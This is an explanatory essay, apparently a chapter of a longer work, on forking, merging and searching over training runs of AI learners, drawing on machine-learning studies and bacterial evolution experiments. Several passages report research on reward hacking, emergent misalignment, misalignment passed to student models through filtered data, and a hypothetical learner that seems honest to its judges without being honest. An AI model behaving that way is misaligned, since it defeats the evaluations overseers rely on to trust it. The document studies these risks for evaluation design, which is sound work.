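In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed chance from the experiment by training two copies on identical data in identical order. The copies differed only by a small change to one copy's weights at a chosen moment. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different regions. By 0.5% of the way through, changes of the same size had much less effect. After the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the starting weights, produced any barrier.

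A developer can't assume that the older a learner is, the more alike its forks will be, because the opposite happened in some tests of language models. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints of BERT from its general training on text and trained them further on specific tasks. On two of the tasks, forks from the oldest checkpoint, after two million steps, had larger barriers than forks from checkpoints at 20,000 or 200,000 steps. When they trained OLMo, a larger language model, on mathematics problems, it was also less stable after longer general training.

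### Forks with equal scores and different habits

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Like Dodge and colleagues' copies, these all started from the same finished language model and differed only by chance. They were therefore late forks, although researchers often cite them as evidence about separate runs.

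On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to catch copies that assume one sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. For example, "The judge thanked the baker" doesn't imply that the baker thanked the judge. On swaps like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

This situation is usually called underspecification, a term that *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) brought into wide use. Several solutions are consistent with the training data and the score, and which one a learner reaches depends on chance. A developer who copied the highest scorer among the 100 would have chosen it from scores that spanned 1.2 points, without knowing how it did on the swaps.

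Even the small differences in ordinary scores can be mostly noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) repeated one kind of further training 1,000 times with BERT-base, the version McCoy and colleagues used. The runs in the top 15% on one set of questions beat the average by only 0.09 percentage points on a second set. The real ability of BERT-large runs varied more, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, ten times that of BERT-base. Dodge and colleagues used BERT-large, so their advice to stop most runs early may not suit a more stable learner.

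*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) tested the straight lines between McCoy's models, using the five that did best on the shortcut test and the five that did worst. The best connected well with one another, and so did the worst, but a barrier separated the two groups. So late forks can end in different regions, and here the regions matched a difference in habit that did not show up in the ordinary score.

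Juneja and colleagues also followed the models during training on another task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Some models near the edge of the shortcut region crossed into the other region, while those deep inside either region moved further in. The paper suggests that connections between young models might predict which habit each one ends up with.

A developer with tested adults could try this method as an early warning. A young fork whose weights connect smoothly to those of an adult with a known bad habit would deserve suspicion, even if it scored very well. But the adults must come from the same ancestor as the fork, because learners raised separately tend to have barriers between them whatever their habits. The method has worked only on narrow reading habits, and nobody has shown that honest and dishonest learners occupy separate regions.

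### Separate runs of one recipe

*PolyPythias* is better evidence about learners raised separately, because its models of each size had different random starts and read their text in different orders. Their overall scores were close, but they agreed less on individual answers. *PolyPythias* measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Between models of the same size, kappa settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, that means two models give the same answer about 62.5% of the time.

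McCoy's forks gave the same answer on 93.1% of ordinary examples. Assuming the three possible answers were equally common, that is a kappa of about 0.9. The comparison with the Pythia models is rough because the tasks differ and those models were weak enough to guess often, and guesses match only by chance. The result still fits the expectation that forks of a finished model answer more alike than separate lineages do.

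Two of the ten largest models scored clearly differently from the others on standard tests. In both, the training error had jumped partway through training. A developer raising eight learners could watch for such jumps without testing the learners' ability or character.

There is less evidence about character. Gender bias scores in *PolyPythias* varied a lot between seeds, but the researchers suspect that unreliable tests caused most of the variation. Other studies start from a finished model and repeat only the last part of an upbringing. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) measured how several ways of training models to be consistent affected existing faults. One method reduced reward hacking by an average of 27.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation between runs of 28.6 points. Reward hacking increased in about a fifth of the runs.

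In other experiments, how the models were trained mattered more than chance. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) compared models that had learned to reward hack under different conditions, with four or five training runs in each. In two of the comparisons, every run in one condition scored higher than every run in the other, which is the most significant result possible with so few runs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) trained a model on narrow harmful data with several learning schedules, trying to get some runs to learn the task without becoming broadly misaligned. It found no strong run that learned the task equally well and behaved better overall.

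The two kinds of result are compatible. Chance matters little when harmful data push every learner in the same direction, but small accidents can determine the outcome when a treatment has a weak or mixed effect. Developers most need to compare upbringings that have a fair chance of producing either a good adult or a bad one, and the effects of those upbringings are probably weak or mixed.

### Mistakes that everyone makes

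Learners can also share mistakes without sharing an ancestor. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. The rate was 97% for two closely related Llama models, but 99.87% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models tended to agree more on their mistakes.

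Voting doesn't remove errors of this kind. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote got 84.3% right, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

Programs written by people have the same weakness. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that different programmers had written from one specification without working together. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Some parts of a problem are hard, and programmers working separately make mistakes on those same parts.

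This limits what a developer gains from separate lineages. In the example of four founders that each had an 18% chance of being bad, suppose half the risk comes from the shared recipe, so there is a 9% chance that the recipe makes every founder bad. The chance that all four are bad is then slightly over 9% instead of one in a thousand, and raising a hundred founders would hardly reduce it. Separate lineages protect against accidents in one upbringing, but a developer also needs different recipes to protect against a flaw in the recipe itself.

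Forks share a training recipe and the chance events that happened before the split. McCoy's 100 forks all got the same 526 of 9,815 ordinary test examples wrong. Some of those examples were probably mislabeled and others were hard for any model, so common ancestry explains only part of the overlap.

Shared faults may at least be easier to repair. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines models that became broadly misaligned after training on harmful examples from one narrow field. Earlier work had found similar internal patterns in models trained separately in this way. In each model, restoring the original contributions of five selected attention heads reduced the misaligned behaviour more than restoring random heads did. If related learners keep a fault in roughly the same place, a developer who finds it in one knows where to look in the others.

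### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Learners can acquire one another's traits even when no weights are copied. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported this in 2025 and call it subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). They told a teacher model, a version of GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

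Worse traits spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues had a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on insecure code write number sequences. They filtered out 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 on the sequences. This student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. Training on the misaligned model's correct solutions to school mathematics problems, filtered to remove any sign of bad intent, had nearly as strong an effect.

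Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. The heart of it is short if the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose the two start with the same weights, and the teacher then changes its weights by a small amount *d*. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs on the training data respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*, and the student's first step goes in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

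*d* · *J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²,

which can't be negative. So the student moves towards the teacher whatever the data are about, unless the teacher's change has no effect on those outputs at all. With different starting weights, the gap between their outputs depends on much more than *d*, and the argument fails. The theorem covers only a single small step and doesn't say how strongly any particular trait will carry over.

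In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, teachers reliably influenced only students with the same starting point. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were the one apparent exception, but they reportedly share a starting point, so their influence on each other seemed to fit the pattern. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found weaker effects between unrelated models. Using small Pythia models, they trained students on numbers from teachers that favoured one animal and compared them with control students whose teachers had no such preference. In the table, the rise is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's favoured animal.

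| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same finished model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The first row shows late forks, the second shows forks made at birth, and the last shows separate lineages. In this family of models, the effect was stronger between more closely related models. With OLMo models, late forks again influenced each other most, but sharing only the starting weights did not clearly strengthen the effect. The largest effects between different Pythia models often came after the students had trained on numbers for so long that their language had begun to deteriorate.

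Whether the teacher and student came from the same model mattered much less with another teaching method, in which the student writes ordinary text and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next word. A preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and students whose teacher came from their own model had no consistent advantage. This is partly because the teacher gives animal words slightly higher probabilities even where the text has nothing to do with animals. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the training signal, the effect fell sharply.

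Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers. The students picked up their teachers' preferences when trained with LoRA, a common method that trains only a small set of added weights, but not when all their weights were trained. The effect also depended on context. One student named the wolf in about 50% of answers when the test used the same standing instructions as its training, but in only 13% without them. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so it isn't only a product of LoRA. The effect may still be too fragile to carry a complicated trait like dishonesty through a long and varied upbringing.

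A developer who wants separate lineages should still watch what the learners study. Learners that share no weights might train on one another's essays or solutions, or learn from one another's marking. Cannell's agents grow up in shared worlds and constantly learn from one another. If a trait can spread that way, eight founders raised in one world are less independent than eight raised in separate worlds.

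### Merging by averaging

Copying also lets a developer merge learners later. The simplest method is to average their weights. Averaging two networks gives exactly the halfway network that Frankle and colleagues tested, so a low barrier means the merged network works about as well as the two originals. Kwok and colleagues review earlier work that averaged networks from different runs, or even different tasks, and sometimes produced a network that performed better than the originals. A developer could send several late forks to different schools and then average them into one learner that keeps some of what each learned.

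Separate lineages usually can't merge like this. One obstacle is that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose the first neuron in one network detects edges and the second detects colours, while another network has the reverse order. Both networks work, but averaging them gives two neurons that each respond partly to edges and partly to colours. Engineers can sometimes solve this by reordering one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging.

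Reordering doesn't help if the networks have learned different things. Kwok and colleagues tried it on forks that had split very early, and the barriers stayed as high as before. They conclude that the forks probably computed different functions, though a better matching method might have found some agreement that theirs missed. Late forks can fail to merge too. Juneja and colleagues found higher error halfway between a model that relied on shared words and one that didn't, even though both came from the same finished BERT.

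A merged learner is also a new individual. Character tests run on its parents don't cover it, and low error on ordinary tasks doesn't show which parent's dispositions it has kept. A developer should therefore save both parents before averaging an honest fork with a more capable one, and test the merged learner's character from scratch.

### The tested adult and the tested recipe

An exact copy of an adult that passed a test has the same weights and memories as the original, so the test result also applies to the copy, at least until it learns something new. A second learner raised by the same recipe, however, may score the same on every ordinary test and still differ on something nobody measured, as McCoy's forks did after a far shorter separation.

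To trust the recipe, a developer needs many adults that grew up separately. If eight such adults all pass a perfect test of character, the true rate of bad adults could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. To bring that upper limit below 5%, the developer needs 59 adults and no failures. Eight forks of one learner provide much less evidence about the recipe because they all had the same early luck, so they count as one case for anything settled before the split.

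Copying can therefore leave the developer not knowing how often the upbringing goes wrong. A developer who plans to repeat the upbringing, perhaps with a larger network, needs to know that rate, but it isn't needed if the developer intends to use only copies of one tested adult.

Simulated worlds make the choice harder. If an upbringing produces a kind adult in a sandbox and a dangerous one in the real world, the cause might be chance or the change of surroundings. Copying the sandbox adult avoids a new childhood, but an adult that grew up in a simulated world of wizards would still have to learn about computers, money and the people who made it. That further learning would make the copy a late fork of the learner that passed the test. The experiments with image networks suggest that it would stay close to its tested self, but those with language models are less reassuring.

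In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell expects agents with the right design to adopt the values of whoever they grow up among. One learner that grows up kind, however well tested, is weak evidence for that claim about the design. A proper test would raise many learners from different random starts, in worlds whose inhabitants want very different things, and check whether each learner ends up caring about its own neighbours. Forks could still show how a learner with a given childhood responds to different later worlds, but if that childhood was unusually lucky, every fork would benefit from the same luck.

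## Can a developer search a tree of possible upbringings?

A developer can send forks of one checkpoint to different schools, save each fork at the end of the stage, and fork it again. The saved learners form a tree of possible upbringings, and deciding which to train next is a search through that tree.

### Nodes, branches and values

Each node in the tree is a checkpoint, and each branch from it is a possible next stage of upbringing. Branches may differ in their lessons, rewards or training settings, or only in their random seed. The final branches end in adults, and a node's value is how well the adults descended from it turn out.

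A checkpoint's value depends on how many adults the developer needs and how accurately it can test them. Suppose four adults descended from checkpoint A score 90, 40, 40 and 40, while four from checkpoint B all score 70. A developer who can test adults accurately and needs only one should prefer A, because its best adult is better. If the developer can't tell good adults from bad, as may happen with character, B is worth more, because an adult picked at random from A's group scores only 52.5 on average. The value also depends on how the developer will raise the descendants, since bad schooling can produce poor adults even from a good checkpoint.

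With b choices at each of d stages, the full tree has bᵈ adults. Four choices at each of six stages give 4⁶, or 4,096. Even with early stages shared, the tree contains 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,460 stages of training, equal to 910 full upbringings. Three quarters of this training is in the last stage, which limits the savings from sharing earlier ones. At Cotra's 2019 price of about $10 million for 10²⁴ operations, the full tree would cost $9.1 billion.

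### Searching part of the tree

A developer can keep a fixed number of branches, a method known as beam search. At each stage, the developer trains every continuation of the learners kept so far and keeps the best few. Keeping two learners takes four stages of training in the first round and eight in each of the other five, for a total of 44, or a little over seven full upbringings. The developer never returns to a discarded learner, even if all the survivors later disappoint.

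Best-first search keeps every checkpoint on a list and always extends the one with the highest score. If its descendants do badly, the developer may return to an older checkpoint that now ranks highest. With raw scores this would rarely happen, because a learner at stage three usually outscores one at stage one, and the search would follow a single lineage. The developer therefore has to judge each learner against what is normal for its stage.

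Monte Carlo tree search comes from game-playing programs. In its basic form, it estimates the value of a position by playing on from there to the end, often with random moves, and adding the result to the record of every position along the way. To decide which branch to try next, a common version called UCT picks the one with the highest value of

v + c√(ln N / n).

Here v is the branch's average result, n is how often the program has tried it, N is how often the program has visited the node above it, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. With c at 0.5, a branch that averages 0.6 over eight tries scores 0.87, while one that averages 0.5 over two tries scores 1.04. The program therefore tries the weaker branch again, because two tries are too few to judge it well. A program can play a game to the end in a fraction of a second, but the same step for a learner requires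 raising it to adulthood.

Population-based training is closest to beam search. It keeps a fixed number of learners of about the same age and creates branches by randomly changing their settings. Unlike beam search, it lets middling learners continue. The original form never returns to older checkpoints, but the version by Xu and colleagues can copy them, which is a step towards best-first search. Successive halving cuts branches without adding any, and raising learners separately creates branches only at the root. Cannell's plan to branch and prune simulated worlds is the same kind of search, with a whole society at each node.

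### Returning to stored states

A search that keeps only the current best candidates can lose track of promising places it has already found. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) calls this detachment. It also describes derailment, in which a program's random moves take it off course before it gets back to a distant place. The paper's method, Go-Explore, avoids both problems by storing the states it has visited and returning to one before exploring.

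The program picks a state from its archive, favoring promising ones, and restores it exactly. It then acts at random from there and adds any new kind of state to the archive. To keep the archive small, it shrinks each screen image until similar ones look the same, and stores one state for each group, or cell. A new state replaces the stored one in its cell only if the program reached it by a better route, such as one with a higher score or fewer steps.

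Ecoffet and colleagues tested Go-Explore on eleven Atari games that were hard to explore or that earlier programs had not mastered. It beat the average human score on all of them. On *Montezuma's Revenge* it scored 43,791, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method, and on *Pitfall* it scored 6,954, where earlier methods had scored nothing. It also found ways for a simulated robot arm to put an object on each of four shelves. A standard learning method never earned a reward on that task in a billion frames of practice.

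Go-Explore stores states of the game, though, and its routes are fixed lists of actions that fail if anything changes. A learner had to practise these routes in a second phase, with random disturbances, before it could play reliably. A developer who restores a learner's own checkpoint doesn't need that phase, because the checkpoint already contains the learner's skills. Derailment isn't a problem either, because the checkpoint restores the learner exactly. Detachment is still a problem whenever a program overwrites a weak learner without saving it.

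To use such an archive for learners, a developer would have to decide which learners count as the same kind. That decision can greatly affect the results. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Ecoffet and colleagues defined the cells by the level, room, position and keys held, and used this information to choose where to return. The average score rose to 1.7 million, above the human record of 1.2 million. Nobody yet knows which features of a young learner would be as useful as the room number in that game.

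### Judging an agent by its clade

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of scoring a node by its descendants. The paper's program searches a tree of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to repair software. Each child is a copy of its parent's code that the parent has edited. The language model's weights never change, so the process only partly resembles an upbringing, but the problem of choosing which node to extend is the same.

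Two earlier methods choose parent agents using the parents' own test scores. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) always modifies the best agent so far, while the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) picks parents at random, with odds that depend on their scores and on how many children they already have. Both are based on the assumption that an agent that repairs software well will also produce good successors.

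Wang and colleagues instead score an agent by its clade, which is the agent together with all its descendants. If S is the number of tests that members of the clade have passed and F is the number they have failed, the estimate is

S / (S + F).

For example, agent A passes 12 of 20 tests, and its two children pass 8 and 7 of 20. Agent B passes 9 of 20, and its two children pass 11 and 13. A scores higher than B, but A's clade (A and its children) passes 45% of its tests overall and B's passes 55%, so B is the more promising parent.

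The program doesn't simply extend the agent with the highest estimate. It uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random number for each agent from a range of plausible success rates and extends the agent with the highest draw. The draws come from the distribution

Beta(τ(1 + S), τ(1 + F)).

This distribution is wide after a few tests and narrow after many. With τ at 1, a clade that has passed 6 of 10 tests wins nearly half its draws against one that has passed 60 of 100, so the program keeps exploring clades that have had few tests. The factor τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It rises from 1 at the start to 10 when a tenth of the budget is left, and the draws then stay close to the estimates.

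The program chooses which agent to test next in the same way, but uses only that agent's own passes and failures. Good agents therefore take more tests and count for more in their clade's total. The program adds a new agent whenever the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests, that allows about 55 agents. At the end, the program picks the agent with the highest cautious estimate of its success rate, so that an agent with 3 passes out of 3 doesn't beat one with 50 out of 60.

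The name refers to the Gödel Machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will be beneficial. Wang and colleagues prove that anyone who knew the true value of each clade could make the same choices as such a machine. They assume that tests are repeatable, that only the final agent matters and that proofs use no resources. But the machine in the proof only chooses between a parent and its newest child. The real program also has to estimate each clade's value from average results, while the true value depends on the best descendant, so support for the estimate has to come from experiments.

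### How well the clade estimate works

After the searches finished, Wang and colleagues measured how well each method's guidance score correlated with the best success rate among an agent's descendants. For the clade estimate, they left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing the best descendant, so that the estimate didn't include the result it was being compared with. SWE-Verified-60 is a set of 60 software repair tasks, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. The weighted correlations give more weight to agents whose scores are based on more tests.

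| Guidance score | SWE-Verified-60, weighted | SWE-Verified-60, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score (DGM) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Clade estimate | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The clade estimate is ahead in every column, though only slightly in the unweighted figures for SWE-Verified-60. Some of its advantage is unsurprising, because it uses the results of an agent's other descendants, and those results don't exist until the descendants have been made and tested. Each method's correlation also comes from its own tree, and agents on the same line are not independent cases because they often share the same best descendant.

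All three methods could run up to 800 tests and started from the same agent, which solved 40% of SWE-Verified-60. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's final agent solved 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for DGM and 50.0% for SICA, which broke down after 360 tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 CPU-hours, compared with 1,231 for DGM. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored 30.5%, DGM 27.1% and SICA 25.4%.

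The lead of 56.7% over 53.3% is a difference of two tasks, 34 against 32, which could easily be chance. The saving in computing time is much larger, but a lot of it probably comes from how the program schedules its work. It can test or modify any agent as soon as a processor is free, while the older methods finish testing each new agent before they make another. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that a clade's record predicts later success better than an agent's own score, but only weak evidence that using the clade's record produces a better final agent.

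### Bacteria restarted from frozen ancestors

Biologists have tested the value of early states more directly, by reviving ancestors and letting them evolve again. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Every day his laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh food, where the bacteria go through six or seven generations. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes a sample of each population, which serves as a checkpoint because the cells can be revived.

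Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, revived four clones from generation 500 of one population. Two were eventual winners, with mutations that later took over the population, and two were eventual losers, whose lines died out. At generation 500, the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed constant, the winners would have been extinct in about 350 generations.

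To find out whether the winners had just been lucky, the researchers started ten new populations from each clone and let all forty evolve for 883 generations. They then took one descendant from each population and had the winners' descendants compete against the losers' descendants.

| Time of comparison | Fitness of eventual winners relative to eventual losers |
|---|---|
| Generation 500 | −6.3% |
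| After the first helpful mutation to spread in the replays (calculated) | −4.5% |
| After 883 generations of replay | +2.1% |

The winners had more room to improve. A selector who looked only one improvement ahead would still have dropped them, because they needed several mutations to catch up.

Part of the reason was that winners and losers had different mutations in the same gene, *topA*. The losers' version raised their fitness early on, but it cancelled most or all of the benefit of a later mutation in *spoT*, a gene that regulates many others. The winners' version left that benefit intact. At the end, six of the twenty winner populations had *spoT* mutations, and none of the twenty loser populations did.

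Woods and colleagues chose these clones because they already knew which lines had survived. The experiment therefore shows that an early ranking can be wrong for reasons already present in the young organism, but it doesn't show how often. Even among these clones, some descendants of the losers beat some descendants of the winners.

### An ability that only later ancestors could gain

The bacteria's food also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. One of the twelve populations gained this ability by about generation 31,500. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) asked whether this took only a very rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or whether earlier changes had to make it possible. If a rare mutation was enough, ancestors from every period should be equally likely to gain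 the ability.

*The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports three sets of replays. In one, populations evolved for about 3,700 generations under the original conditions. In the other two, the researchers spread huge numbers of cells on plates where citrate was the only food and waited for colonies to appear. The table groups the replays by the age of the ancestor and shows how many produced citrate users.

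| Replay | Ancestors up to generation 15,000 | Ancestors from generation 20,000 on |
|---|---|---|
| Evolving populations | 0 of 12 | 4 of 60 |
| Plates watched for 59 days | 0 of 40 | 5 of 300 |
| Plates watched for 45 days | 0 of 800 | 8 of 2,000 |

The largest experiment was inconclusive by itself (p = 0.08), but the combined result was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). At least one earlier mutation had made the ability attainable without providing it.

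In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) later sorted the replayed clones into three families, or clades, which had coexisted for more than 10,000 generations before the ability to use citrate appeared. In the clade that eventually gained the ability, 8 of 37 clones had produced citrate users in the replays, compared with 2 of 55 and 2 of 97 in the others. Testing for citrate use beforehand could not have distinguished the clades, because no member of any clade could use it yet. The researchers knew of no other trait that marked the promising clones, so they had to raise descendants to find them.

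Even after the ability to grow on citrate appeared, it was nearly lost. The first citrate users grew very poorly on citrate. They rose to 19% of the population by generation 32,500, then fell to about 1% by generation 33,000, before improved descendants took over. A selector who kept only the most common type at that point would have discarded the ability. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, conclude that the innovation depended on the lineage keeping its potential to adapt until competition eased.

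Bacteria evolve by mutation in populations of hundreds of millions, so none of these percentages carry over to learners. The experiments are more useful for their method, which is to judge an early state by what grows from it. This works only if replays from one state tend to turn out alike. In their review of many such experiments, *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018), Blount, Lenski and Losos found that closely related populations often repeat one another, especially in overall fitness. But populations that are equally fit where they evolved often differ more when moved elsewhere. A few descendants may therefore be a better guide to a checkpoint's prospects on familiar tasks than to how its other descendants would behave in a new setting.

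Selecting for potential can also change what evolves. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment by Barnett and colleagues, who forced populations of another bacterium to switch repeatedly between two ways of living. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutates very easily, which let it switch quickly. A developer who rewards clades for continued improvement might likewise end up with learners that change easily. That could be useful for ability, but a developer usually wants good character to remain stable.

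### Descendants cost a full upbringing

In the eight-place example, a developer might want to judge each learner at the end of stage one by raising two of its forks to adulthood. That would take 8 + 8 × 2 × 3 = 56 stages of training, but the budget is 32. Raising one adult from each learner would take exactly 32 stages, but this is the separate design. Once the developer had learned how good the early checkpoints were, there would be no stages left to train more copies of them.

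The developer could save part of the budget for returning to an earlier checkpoint. For instance, the developer raises four learners separately, which takes 16 stages, and tests them as adults. The developer then returns to the winner's checkpoint from the end of stage three and raises 16 forks of it through stage four. We can calculate the gain with the stage model, in which σ is the spread of separately raised adults and each of the four stages contributes equally.

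- The best of four adults is 1.03σ above average, and three quarters of that lead, or 0.77σ, comes from the first three stages.
- The best of sixteen forks gains 1.77 × σ/2, or 0.88σ, in the last stage.

The total is 1.65σ, compared with 1.42σ for eight separate upbringings. The developer needs only an accurate test of adults, not an early signal. Going back further, to the end of stage one, would be worse on this budget. The developer could make only five forks, and the best of them would average 1.26σ.

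This plan needs twenty tests instead of eight. With eight places it also takes six stages of time instead of four, because the sixteen forks have to train in two batches. The calculation assumes that the forks' scores spread by 0.5σ during the last stage, as much as unrelated learners' scores would. If they spread by less than about 0.37σ, eight separate upbringings do better. Frankle and colleagues' work on image networks suggests that late forks may well stay closer than that.

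Noise increases the amount of testing needed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine spread 800 tests over 55 agents, or about 15 each. With that few tests, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Pooling the tests of ten relatives lowers the error to 4 points, which is an advantage of scoring clades, but the pooled rate describes the family and may be wrong for any one member.

Wang and colleagues also found that early scores were too high. Easy tasks usually finish sooner than hard ones, so many agents had a perfect record after their first ten results. The bias didn't fade to a barely visible level until agents had more than 50 results. A developer who mixes quick exams with long trials of character would have the same problem if the search acted on results as they came in.

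### Learners that suit the test

The wider the search, the more likely it is to find a learner that does well on the test for the wrong reason. Suppose one learner in a thousand learns to seem perfectly honest to the judges without being honest. The chance of getting at least one such learner is 0.8% among eight learners and 98% among the 4,096 adults of the full tree. If the full tree contains one, the search will probably choose it because it has a top score.

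This may have happened to some extent in the larger experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used 500 repair tasks and 8,000 tests. The best agent solved 61.4% of the tasks used in the search, 8.2 points more than the starting agent's 53.2%. On 207 tasks not used in the search, it solved 40.1%, a gain of 5.3 points from 34.8%. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to new tasks. The gain on these tasks may have been smaller because of overfitting, in which the search adapts the agent to particular tasks, or because the new tasks were harder to improve on.

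The usual protection is to reserve some tests for the final choice. But if the chosen adult fails and the developer returns to the tree for another, the reserved tests become part of the search, and each further attempt makes them less reliable. Reserved tests of character should also differ in kind from those used in the search, because repeating the same test corrects for the winner's curse but doesn't catch a learner that consistently fools the judges.
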